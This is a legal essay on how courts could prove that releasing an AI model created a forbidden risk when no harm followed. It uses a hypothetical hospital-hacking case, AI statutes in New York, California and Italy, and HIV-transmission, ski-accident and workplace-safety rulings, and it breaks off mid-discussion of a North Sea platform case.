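# Proving that an AI deployment was dangerous when no harm occurred

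## What has to be proved when nothing has gone wrong

A person commits an endangerment offence by creating a forbidden risk, whether or not harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anything, for example, has still committed a crime. Legislators have recently begun to write similar rules for developers who release AI systems that are too dangerous. Such rules are attractive where the feared accident is very large, because punishment after a disaster does little for the victims. But proof is difficult, because a court has to decide how dangerous a release was when it has hurt nobody, and the evidence may be test results, company documents and experts who disagree.

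The example throughout is an invented case. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model that is good at writing and testing software. Before release, the developer's own testers try the model on computer-intrusion tasks and report that, in their opinion, it could help attackers disable hospital systems, including those that hold patient records and control drug dispensing. Managers read their report, add some safeguards meant to stop the model from giving that kind of help, and release the model to the public. A year passes without an attack. A prosecutor then charges the developer with deploying a dangerous AI system.

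### Working forwards from the release

Suppose intruders had used the model to shut down a hospital and patients had died. The charge could be one of causing harm, such as manslaughter. The prosecutor would work backwards from the deaths, using server logs to show how the intruders got in and their saved conversations with the model to show what help they received. Doctors could testify about which patients would have lived had the systems stayed up. The two sides would probably dispute causation, because the intruders might have managed without the model, but they would not need to argue about whether such an attack was possible.

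When no harm has occurred, the prosecutor has to prove an act, a risk above the legal threshold, and a mental state. The act is the release, which the developer is unlikely to deny. Some offences also require proof that the developer failed to do something, such as put a safeguard in place.

The mental state is what the developer intended, knew or should have noticed, and offences differ in which of these they require. A reckless developer is aware of a risk and takes it without justification. A grossly negligent one takes far less care than a competent developer would, perhaps without noticing the risk at all. The testers' report is the prosecutor's best document for proving the mental state, because it shows that the managers had received a warning. It is weaker evidence that the danger was real, because testers can be wrong. A company that ignores a mistaken warning may have behaved badly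 without endangering anyone.

Most of the difficulty lies in proving the risk itself. Risk here combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm if it occurs. A common method is to multiply the two, which gives the expected harm, and to add up the products where several outcomes are possible. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equals the certainty of one death, although many people would not regard the two as equally bad and a statute need not treat them alike. For an endangerment offence, the relevant risk is *ex ante*, meaning that it is judged as of the time of the act, without knowledge of the outcome.

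Sometimes a prosecutor can prove danger almost as easily without an injury as with one. Suppose someone loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a friend and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Anyone who saw the loading can count the chambers and work out that the gun had about a one in six chance of firing, and that the friend would probably have died if it had.

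With the AI model there is nothing comparable to count. The danger depends on a series of uncertain events. Somebody who wants to attack a hospital has to choose this model and get past its safeguards. The model then has to give help that the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere, the attack has to defeat the hospital's defences, and patients have to come to harm before the staff restore the systems. A real attack would have shown that all of this can happen, how it happens, and how severe the harm is. Without one, the prosecutor needs separate evidence for each step and a defensible way of combining the steps.

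An injury is imperfect evidence that the conduct before it was dangerous, because careful people sometimes cause freak accidents. But it does give investigators a definite event to explain. With no injury to point to, the prosecutor in the hospital case has to describe a range of events that did not occur and persuade a court that, on the day of the release, they were too likely or too terrible to risk.

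### How sure the court has to be

The fact-finder, who is either a jury or a judge sitting without one, decides what the evidence has proved. The standard of proof is how sure the fact-finder must be. In most civil cases in English-speaking countries, where the stake is usually money or a court order, the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not to be true. Lawyers call this the balance of probabilities or the preponderance of the evidence. In a criminal case, the prosecutor has to prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. This standard is far more demanding, and courts generally decline to put a number on it.

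An endangerment trial therefore involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability of harm, which is part of what the prosecutor has to prove. The other is the fact-finder's confidence that the prosecutor has proved it. Let *r* be the risk that the release created and *t* the threshold in the law. A civil court has to decide whether *r* was more likely than not above *t*, and a criminal court has to decide whether the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt that it was. Neither court has to find that harm was more likely than not.

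The revolver created only about a one-in-six chance of death, but a jury can be sure of that figure beyond reasonable doubt, and can convict if the law forbids imposing a danger of that size. In the hospital case, a juror may well think that the release probably created a grave risk but still have real doubts, because the experts' estimates are so far apart. On those findings, the developer would be held liable in a civil case but acquitted in a criminal one.

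### The law in December 2026

New York came close to an endangerment rule for AI and then withdrew it. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applied to large developers of "frontier models", which it identified mainly by the computing power and money used to train them. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a developer from deploying such a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by an AI model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

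A developer could break this rule without causing any harm, and the rule did not require proof of any mental state. To win a civil penalty, the state's attorney general would have had to prove the deployment and the unreasonable risk, presumably to the civil standard. Some of the evidence could have come from records the Act required. Developers had to record their safety tests and results, as far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for five years after the model went out of use.

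Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memorandum that accompanied the first signature, in which Hochul objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the whole article. It removed the ban on deployment, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* confirms, and the duty to keep replicable test records. The original text was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, 19 March, so the ban may have been in force for about a week.

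Most of the replacement came from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the statute's text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model in one of these ways:

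- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. New York's amended Act uses the same definition.

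| | New York, as first signed | New York, as amended | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deployment above a level of risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Or damage to property | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
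| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The two current laws mostly penalize paperwork violations. California's penalty clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own published safety framework. New York's list is almost identical. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A developer breaks neither law by releasing a frightening model if it publishes an honest account of the model and follows its own framework.

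Some cases could still involve proof that a model was dangerous. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that called its model safe might end up in court over how unsafe it was. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. A developer could also promise in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk. Breaking that promise would be a violation, but the developer would have chosen the threshold itself.

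The hospital case would probably fall outside the American definitions, because they cover a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here the model only advised human intruders. The original RAISE Act had much the same gap. A prosecutor would need evidence that the model could run the attack largely by itself once someone had started it. Bills are pending in Congress, and Cooley reports that the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws.

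Italy has gone further and created a crime. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, which took effect on 30 September (Studio Cataldi, *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*), added article 437-bis to the penal code. *Intelligenza artificiale, arrivano i primi reati specifici* (Troccoli, 2026) described it as one of the first cases in Europe of specific criminal liability for people who develop, modify or use high-risk AI without adequate safety guarantees.

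The fullest account of the offence is Rinaldini (2026), *Intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary on the draft that the government sent to parliament. Ministers changed some of the text before final approval, adding separate treatment for professional users who deliberately omit human oversight. In the draft, a person commits the crime by failing to adopt technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions or alterations of a high-risk AI system, or by omitting the necessary human oversight, if a concrete danger results. The crime can arise at any stage from design and training to marketing and professional use. The prison term is one to five years if the danger is to an individual's life or safety, and two to eight if it is to public safety or the security of the state. Deliberately altering a high-risk system carries a longer term, up to ten years. Gross negligence is enough for the crime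 of omission, but the sentence is reduced by a sixth to a third.

A company is also liable if a manager or employee commits the crime in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi counts money saved on safety checks, or an earlier launch, as such an advantage.

Rinaldini contrasts this with another AI crime in the same code, the harmful spreading of deepfakes (faked images, video or voices that pass as real), which is complete only when a victim suffers unjust harm. Article 437-bis requires no victim, but it requires a *concrete* danger, one that existed in the particular case. Under a drink-driving law with a fixed alcohol limit, by contrast, the prosecutor has to prove only the reading, not that the driver endangered anyone.

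The hospital case would be difficult to prosecute even in Italy. "High-risk" is a term from the European Union's AI Act and depends on a system's purpose and actual use. The listed uses include critical infrastructure, but this means systems that help to run the infrastructure, and a general-purpose model that somebody might use to attack a hospital does not obviously qualify. It could also be hard to show that the developer left out a required technical measure, because the measures in the draft are those that prevent malfunctions or alterations, and a model that gives an attacker exactly the help requested has arguably not malfunctioned.

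Rinaldini worries most about gross negligence. Technical standards for AI change fast, and even a diligent operator has trouble foreseeing what a complex system will do, so a court that reads the article broadly could punish people who aren't really at fault. The requirement of concrete danger offers some protection, because a lapse in safety procedure is a crime only if it caused such a danger. How much protection it offers depends on the proof judges require. When nobody has been harmed, the missing safeguard may be both the forbidden conduct and the most vivid evidence of danger, and a judge who simply infers the danger from the omission is convicting for the omission alone. According to Rinaldini, the article also gives no figure for how probable the harm must be before a danger counts as concrete.

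## How likely and how serious the harm must be

Like Italy's law, most endangerment laws give no figure for the forbidden risk. They describe it with a word such as "substantial", "likely", "material" or "unreasonable", and leave the courts to decide which risks fit. Judges seldom translate the word into a percentage, but sometimes the evidence includes one, and the ruling then shows whether the legal threshold lies above or below it.

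Prosecutions of people who hid an HIV infection from their sexual partners are the best source of figures on the likelihood of harm. Doctors can estimate the chance of transmission from a single act, and in many of these cases the partner never caught the virus. Canadian judges and American military judges have heard very similar medical evidence and reached opposite results.

### A "realistic possibility" in Canada

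Clato Mabior, who lived in Winnipeg, had sex with nine women without telling them that he had HIV. None of them caught it. Prosecutors charged him with nine counts of aggravated sexual assault, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. They argued that the women's consent was invalid. In Canadian law, consent to sex does not count if the accused obtained it by fraud. Under an earlier case, *R. v. Cuerrier* (1998), silence about HIV is fraud if the partner would have refused sex had they been told, and the sex caused serious bodily harm or created a "significant risk" of it. Because none of the women had caught HIV, Mabior's guilt depended on how large the risk had been.

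The three courts that heard Mabior's case each interpreted "significant" differently. The trial judge counted any risk of transmission, however small, and convicted him on six counts. The Manitoba Court of Appeal required a high risk and upheld only two convictions. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Mabior* (2012), Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin set the threshold between the two, at a "realistic possibility" of transmission. She reasoned that counting any risk would make the word "significant" pointless, while requiring a high risk would give too little weight to how serious HIV is.

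For sex without a condom with a man whose HIV is untreated, the expert witness put the chance of transmission at between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 384 per act, and a review of 43 publications put it at 1 in 1,250 in high-income countries. According to the medical evidence, consistent condom use cuts the chance by 80%, and antiretroviral treatment, which lowers the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), cuts it by 89% to 96%. The court gave no figure for the two precautions combined, but if they work independently, readers can calculate one by multiplying the fractions of the risk that remain after each.

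| Precautions | Chance of transmission per act | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 384 | Realistic possibility |
| Condom only | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,900 | Realistic possibility not ruled out |
| Low viral load only | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,500 | Realistic possibility |
| Both | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 17,500 | Speculative possibility |

The appeal concerned four of the women. Mabior's viral load had been low with all four, but he had used a condom with only one of them. The court upheld the acquittal for that woman and restored the convictions for the other three. He had not challenged the two convictions that the Court of Appeal had upheld, so five of the nine counts ended in conviction.

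The court had both medical and legal reasons for requiring both precautions. Condoms fail and people misuse them, and the expert thought the risk with a condom might still be more than negligible. A treated patient's viral load can also rise temporarily, for example because of a common infection. On the legal side, the defence wanted prosecutors to prove the risk in each case with medical evidence. McLachlin objected that this would lead to long expert testimony at every trial and conflicting judgments, and that people should be able to tell beforehand whether an act is a crime. So the court turned a vague level of risk into two precautions that a person can check in advance. Legislators could similarly list the safeguards that make an AI release lawful, but they would need better evidence than now exists about how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

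The Supreme Court of Canada decided a companion case, *R. v. D.C.* (2012), on the same day. D.C. had HIV, but treatment had made the virus undetectable in her blood. She had sex with a man once before telling him about her infection. They later lived together for four years, and he never caught it. The court held that she had still needed to use a condom if she did not tell him, but it acquitted her because the evidence did not prove that they had gone without one. The man was the only witness who said so, and the trial judge did not believe him. The judge had relied instead on speculation about an old note from her doctor.

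Hartford's *Case comment* (2014) recalculates the transmission rates from the same expert evidence and concludes that the court's use of statistics leads to logical contradictions and leaves people unsure when they are liable. On the figures in the table, a condom divides the risk by five, so six acts with a condom carry more total risk than one act without. Oddly, a man with a low viral load could face life imprisonment for that one act without a condom, but the six acts with a condom would not be a crime.

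The oddity comes from counting risk per act, and the choice of unit matters at least as much for AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each conversation with the model in the hospital case has a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a deadly attack. If users hold 100 million conversations in a year and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is nearly one in ten. A prosecutor would count the risk over the whole deployment and would have a good argument for it, because the act charged is the release.

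Figures this small are also easy to get wrong. *Risks, numbers and criminal responsibility* (2012), a post on a New Zealand law blog, tried to work out the threshold implied by *R. v. Mabior* but apparently misread 0.08% as a probability of 0.008, which is ten times too high. It concluded that the court had treated as criminal a risk about ten times an average Briton's yearly risk of dying in a road accident. With the error corrected, the two risks are about the same. The chance of transmission with a low viral load and no condom is about 1 in 15,600, and the blog's figure for the yearly road risk is 1 in 16,800.

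McLachlin left room for medical advances, and later studies of couples in which only one partner had HIV found no case in which someone whose treatment suppressed the virus had passed it on. In December 2018 the Attorney General of Canada directed federal prosecutors not to charge people who had kept their viral load below 200 copies per millilitre of blood, whether or not they used condoms. D.C. would not be prosecuted under that policy. But the directive did not overrule the court, and it binds only federal prosecutors, who handle such cases in the three northern territories.

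### "Likely" and "substantial" in the United States

David Gutierrez, a technical sergeant in the US Air Force, also hid his HIV infection from several sexual partners, and there was no evidence that he had infected any of them. A military judge convicted him of aggravated assault, which required a means or force "likely" to produce death or grievous bodily harm. The prosecution's expert put the risk from unprotected vaginal sex at no more than 1 in 500 and thought the true figure was probably lower.

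Under the military courts' earlier decisions, a 1-in-500 chance of transmitting HIV would have been enough for aggravated assault. Under *United States v. Joseph* (1993), HIV had to be likely to do grave harm once a person caught it, but the chance of catching it only had to be more than fanciful, speculative or remote. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces abandoned that approach in *United States v. Gutierrez* (2015). The judges found no statute, dictionary or case outside the HIV decisions that defined "likely" so weakly, and held that the word must mean the same in every aggravated assault. They concluded that an event with a 1-in-500 chance is not "likely" in plain English. They reversed the conviction for aggravated assault and affirmed one for a lesser assault, which requires an offensive touching but no particular degree of danger.

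A risk of 1 in 500 is seven times the highest figure in the table for the three convictions that the Canadian court restored. Much of the difference comes from the statutes, since "likely" is a stronger word than "significant". But the judges also treated severity differently. The Canadian judges required a lower probability because HIV is so grave. The American judges accepted that HIV was grave enough, then asked separately whether transmission was likely. They did not say how high the probability had to be.

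Ordinary American criminal law often uses the word "substantial" instead, and one of the fuller explanations of it comes from a Colorado case about a skiing accident. In 1997 Nathan Hall, a lift operator and former ski racer, lost control on Vail mountain, hit another skier and killed him. Prosecutors charged Hall with reckless manslaughter. Although a man had died, they still had to show that Hall had consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk of death, and two lower courts held that the evidence fell short. One of them reasoned that the risk was substantial only if death was more likely than not.

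The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000) rejected that reading and sent the case for trial. A risk well below 50% can be substantial if the possible harm is grave, and the court's example was a revolver with one loaded chamber. A high probability of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk. Hall was convicted of criminally negligent homicide and sentenced to 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. In Colorado, that crime also requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but one the defendant failed to notice. The jurors evidently thought the risk was large enough, but were less sure that Hall had been aware of it.

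Two other parts of the opinion would matter in the hospital case, and the first is how specifically the court described the conduct. A detective had testified that he knew of only two other fatal collisions between skiers at Vail in eleven years, which suggests that skiing there, even rather fast, seldom kills anyone else. The court refused to judge skiing in general and considered what Hall had been doing, which was skiing straight down a bumpy slope, off balance and unable to stop. Similarly, driving a truck is not especially dangerous, but driving one with failing brakes on a highway is. The AI developer's lawyers would like the jury to think about "releasing a chatbot", which companies do all the time. The prosecutor would describe the conduct as releasing this model with these safeguards, after the testers had written that report.

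The risk must also be "unjustifiable". A surgeon may perform an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. The risk is substantial, but the purpose justifies it. The developer could likewise admit that the risk was substantial and still defend the release by pointing to the model's benefits, such as helping people write and repair software, including the software that hospitals use. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against a disaster that has not happened. New York's repealed ban on "unreasonable" risk would probably have led to a similar argument.

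### Trading probability against severity

Both the Canadian and the Colorado judges used a sliding scale, in which the law requires a lower probability when the harm is graver. McLachlin wrote that the two factors "vary inversely". Taken literally, this means that when the harm is ten times as bad, a tenth of the probability is enough. If the law forbids expected harm above some amount *k*, and the possible harm has severity *h*, then the probability must exceed *k/h*.

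Neither court has applied the formula strictly, and the formula would be hard to reconcile with the cases. McLachlin cited a lower-court decision, *R. v. Jones* (2002), which held that a 1% to 2.5% risk of transmitting hepatitis C was too low to be significant. If the risk in Mabior's three restored convictions was about 1 in 15,600, HIV would have to be more than 150 times as bad as hepatitis C for the expected harm to be as great, and nobody in the case argued that it was. McLachlin mentioned *Jones* to show that courts had not treated every risk as significant, and left the threshold for other diseases undecided.

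The scale is harder to apply when the harm is enormous. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has an expected harm of one death, six times that of pulling the trigger of the revolver. On the formula, anyone who would convict the person with the revolver should convict here too. But a one-in-a-million event is not "likely" in any ordinary sense, and the Canadian court called a chance between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 17,500 speculative, though only one person's infection was at stake. The Colorado opinion gives a prosecutor the best chance because it sets no minimum probability, but one-in-a-million odds would still leave a jury wide latitude to acquit.

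A factory that gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer has an expected harm of one death. So does an activity with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them at once, and each person's own risk is the same in both cases. But the chance that somebody dies is about 63% for the factory and one in a million for the other activity. Words like "likely" and "realistic possibility" naturally describe the chance that something bad will happen at all, so a standard that uses them would rate the factory as far more dangerous, even though the expected harm is equal.

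There is a serious case for convicting someone who created only a tiny chance of catastrophe. Gambling with a million lives is worse than gambling with one, and if many developers each take such a chance year after year, the total risk may become large. But without a minimum probability, a prosecutor can always make up for a weaker chance by imagining a bigger catastrophe, and deploying almost any powerful technology would then be criminal. Few experts could also tell a one-in-a-million risk from one a hundred times smaller.

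The American AI laws test each factor separately instead of using the formula. California and New York set a minimum severity, and also require that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Once the possible deaths exceed the minimum, a higher number, such as a million instead of 51, makes no difference to the first test and does not obviously make the second easier to meet. Separate tests make sense for a law with penalties, but a court applying them could treat a small chance of a vast disaster more leniently than a moderate chance of a much smaller one, even where the vast disaster has the higher expected toll.

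### Regulators need less

Officials who write safety rules for the future can act on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, under a law covering additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). A smaller panel of the court had first sided with the companies, but the full court vacated that opinion and reheard the case (Environmental Law Reporter, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1976).

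The majority reasoned that endangering means threatening harm, whether or not any harm occurs. According to a comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, the judges read the law as precautionary, so the agency's head could act without factual proof of harm and make policy judgments in assessing the risk. They also deferred to the agency's reading of the statute.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene Case, showed that such powers have limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had tightened its limit on workers' exposure to benzene, a known carcinogen, and the court struck down the new limit as beyond the agency's authority. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-journal comment, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing",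 but the phrase "significant risk" has lasted. An agency has to find a significant risk, and the fact that a substance can cause cancer is not enough. It may still rely on scientific evidence of potential harm, without waiting for workers to fall ill.

These decisions would help a regulator who wanted to restrict the release of an AI model much more than they would help a prosecutor. A court reviewing a regulation asks whether the agency had an adequate basis for its judgment, and often defers to it. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor's view of the risk deserves no deference, and the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt.

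Britain's workplace safety law falls between the two. Breaking it is a crime that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt, but the threshold of danger is very low. Employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not expose the public to health or safety risks. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in a museum building's cooling towers. Nobody had fallen ill, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The court held that "risk" meant a possibility of danger, and that a narrower reading would make the law much harder to enforce.

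Later judges excluded the most far-fetched possibilities. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords held that the Act does not cover risks that are "trivial or fanciful". In *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), the Court of Appeal applied this to a firm that had fitted the electric controls to gates that crushed a nine-year-old boy. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the firm should have foreseen the danger, and that the jury decides whether a risk is trivial or fanciful. The court softened the point about foresight in a 2011 case involving a company called Tangerine. According to Local Government Lawyer, the jury now considers whether the danger was foreseeable when deciding whether there was a material risk. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* quotes the same judgment as confirming that an employer can commit these offences without injuring anyone.

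In *Chargot*, Lord Hope also warned that when nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must identify the particular risk and prove that it existed, not just assert it. He said this is different from a case where a worker has been hurt, because there the facts themselves show the risk. The prosecution therefore still needs evidence, even though the threshold is low. The low threshold is also easier to justify in this setting because an employer who did everything reasonably practicable has a defence.

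The choice of word could decide the hospital case. If the law required only a more than fanciful possibility of danger, the testers' report might be enough, provided the jury believed it. If it required a "realistic possibility", the prosecutor would have to support each step from the attacker's choice of model to the harm to patients. If it required that harm be "likely", the prosecution would probably fail unless the evidence was extraordinary.

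| Case | Legal words | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mabior*, low viral load, no condom | "Significant risk", meaning a realistic possibility | About 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 3,500 | Three convictions restored |
| *Mabior*, low viral load and condom | The same | About 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 17,500 | Acquittal upheld |
| *Jones* | "Significant risk" | 1% to 2.5% | Not significant |
| *Gutierrez* | "Likely" | At most 1 in 500 | Aggravated assault reversed, lesser assault affirmed |
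| *Hall* | "Substantial and unjustifiable risk" | No fixed figure, can be well below 50% | Sent for trial |
| *Science Museum* | "Risks", meaning a possibility of danger | No fixed figure | Prosecution succeeded |
| *Ethyl* (regulation) | "Will endanger" | No fixed figure | Lead limits upheld |
| Benzene Case (regulation) | "Significant risk" | No fixed figure | Benzene limit struck down |

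## The moment and the knowledge by which danger is judged

An English lodger named Parker wanted the council to rehouse the woman he lodged with, so he set fire to her sofa while she was out. The house shared a wall with the one next door. The neighbours were out too, but Parker had not checked. Prosecutors charged him with damaging property while reckless about endangering life, and he replied that he had never endangered anyone. Stark (2019), in *The Reasonableness in Recklessness*, explains that this was a bad legal argument because the statute requires only that the defendant was reckless about the danger, but adds that laypeople may think Parker had a point.

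The developer in the hospital case could likewise argue that, with no attack, its release was harmless all along.

Johnson (2011), in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, describes and rejects a philosophical version of this defence. In this version, someone who knew every fact about the world at the moment of the act could work out whether harm would follow. (Quantum effects are too small to matter here.) For that observer, the probability of harm is always either 1 or 0, and it was 0 if no harm occurred.

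If this argument were right, a careful surgeon whose patient dies of a very rare reaction would have exposed that patient to certain death. The revolver's one-in-six chance would also disappear, because anyone who could see where the round had stopped would put the probability at either 1 or 0. Any probability in between leaves out some facts. The argument therefore shows that a court must decide which facts to leave out, but not that the release was safe. It is also weaker for a model still in use at the time of trial, because the attack could still happen.

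### Three meanings of risk

Lawyers use "risk" in at least three ways. The *actual risk* depends on the facts, whether or not anybody knows them. The *reasonable estimate* is what a sensible person would have concluded from the evidence available at the time. The *defendant's belief* is how likely the defendant thought the harm was.

Suppose a woman points an empty gun that she believes, with good reason, is loaded. There is no actual risk that she will shoot anyone, but a reasonable estimate of the risk would be high, and so is her own.

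In *Com. v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania ruled that the crime of recklessly endangering another person requires "Danger, and not merely the apprehension of danger". Mary Trowbridge had quarrelled with two police officers in 1976, fetched her son's BB gun and aimed it at them, and they took cover and drew their own guns. The court reversed her conviction because the prosecution had no evidence that the gun was loaded. Her own belief was not at issue, but on this reasoning someone who wrongly thought the gun was loaded could not be convicted of this crime either.

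The rule still held in 2025, when the Superior Court of Pennsylvania repeated in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Scott Murray* that the prosecutor must prove an "actual present ability" to inflict harm. A bullet from Murray's bedroom had gone through the wall into the kitchen next door. Murray had told a detective that the gun went off by accident, and the court reversed his conviction on a different ground, that nothing showed he had been aware of a risk and ignored it. So a Pennsylvania prosecutor must prove both the actual risk and the defendant's awareness of it.

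Other states are stricter about guns. Vermont's statute presumes danger when a person knowingly points a firearm at someone, "whether or not the firearm actually was loaded" (WomensLaw, *1025. Recklessly endangering another person*). In North Dakota, the majority in *State v. Meier* held that creating a potential for harm is enough, even if nobody was in danger. A separate opinion objected that whether the gun was loaded is an essential issue.

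Actual risk also depends on which facts are taken into account. The Pennsylvania judges cited with approval an earlier case that upheld the conviction of a defendant who had pulled the trigger on a live cartridge that misfired. But anyone who knew the cartridge was faulty would have put the chance of a shot at zero in that case too. The judges treated the loading of the gun as a fact and the misfire as luck, and did not explain why.

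The same distinction could be useful for AI. If experts retest the model in the hospital case and find that it was much weaker than the developer's testers feared, and could never have helped anyone disable a hospital, it resembles the empty gun. If it could have helped, but the people who attack hospitals happened to choose other tools, it resembles the misfire. A court could hold fixed the abilities and safeguards of the model the developer released, and treat the attackers' choices as chance. Hospitals' defences are harder to classify, because they existed on the day of the release but the developer did not control them or know much about them.

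| Case | Actual risk | Reasonable estimate | Defendant's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty gun, believed loaded for good reason | None | High | High |
| Loaded gun, carelessly believed empty | High | High | None |
| Model weaker than its testers reasonably feared | Low | High | High |
| Dangerous model that nobody tested | High | Depends on which evidence counts | Low or none |

### Whose knowledge should count

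Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, two American criminal law theorists, would judge danger only by what the defendant believed. Their book *Crime and Culpability* (2009), written with Stephen Morse, starts from the point that risk makes sense only to someone with incomplete information. They object to using a reasonable person's perspective because they see no principled way to decide which facts that person would know. Johnson's example is a California woman whose two large dogs killed a neighbour, which raises the question of how much a reasonable person knows about the dangers of that breed.

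They also argue that people's blameworthiness depends on what they believed. Stark imagines a second arsonist, Barker, who does exactly what Parker did, with the same beliefs, but whose neighbours are at home. Their choices were equally bad, and they differ only in luck. Simons reports in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that, by the same reasoning, a driver who takes a blind bend much too fast deserves the same punishment whether or not a car is coming the other way.

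The drawback of this view is that people would be guilty even if their fears were foolish. Stark discusses a law professor who takes his children to a conference in Tel Aviv after seeing reports of violence, and learns on arrival that the violence is all in Ramallah. He thought he was putting them in serious danger, so on the belief view he is guilty of endangering them. Stark would convict him only if his belief was reasonable.

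The results would be even odder for AI developers, because Alexander and Ferzan would not punish anyone for a risk that the person failed to notice. A developer who greatly overestimated the danger of a harmless model could be guilty, while one who released a dangerous model without considering the risk would not be, so the law would favour companies whose staff underestimate danger.

Defenders of objective risk think that people can be wrong about whether they are endangering others. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argues in *Criminalizing Endangerment* that I endanger someone by creating a significant risk of harm, whether or not I realize it. But this leaves open which facts go into the calculation, and there are several proposals:

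- Johnson would use only what the defendant *knew*, which excludes false beliefs. The Model Penal Code, a draft that many American states have copied, measures risk by "the circumstances known to" the defendant, and courts judge police searches in a similar way.
- John Oberdiek, whose view Stark now leans towards, would ask for the gravest probability that a reasonable person would have estimated from the evidence the defendant had.
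- Westen (2011), in *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law*, gives up on probability for most of these crimes and relies on counterfactuals. As Stark describes the test, the jury considers how easily things could have gone differently and ended in harm.

Johnson's method is hard to apply to the weaker model because the testers falsely believed that it could disable hospital systems. A court would have to discard that belief and recalculate the risk from what the testers actually knew, such as the model's scores. Stark objects that it is often unclear which beliefs were true. Westen's test doesn't require a court to separate true beliefs from false ones, but it depends on what jurors can imagine, and some AI disasters are much easier to imagine than to cause.

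Oberdiek's question is probably the most workable for an AI release. The prosecutor could show independent specialists only the results the developer had on the day of release and ask what they would have concluded. The drawback is that a company could be convicted over a model that turned out to be harmless, if a competent tester would have feared it. Legislators may accept that, as they do for drunk drivers on empty roads, but they should say so in the statute. Italy's new crime requires a concrete danger, and a defendant there would presumably argue that a harmless model cannot create one.

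### What investigators find out later

New evidence about a model may come to light after its release. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in a case about a Chevron oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Safety inspectors visited the platform in April 2013 and decided that corroded stairways and gratings around the helicopter deck might give way, so they served a notice prohibiting their use until Chevron fixed them. Chevron appealed, removed the metal and had it tested. Every piece passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had damaged by hitting it with an axe.

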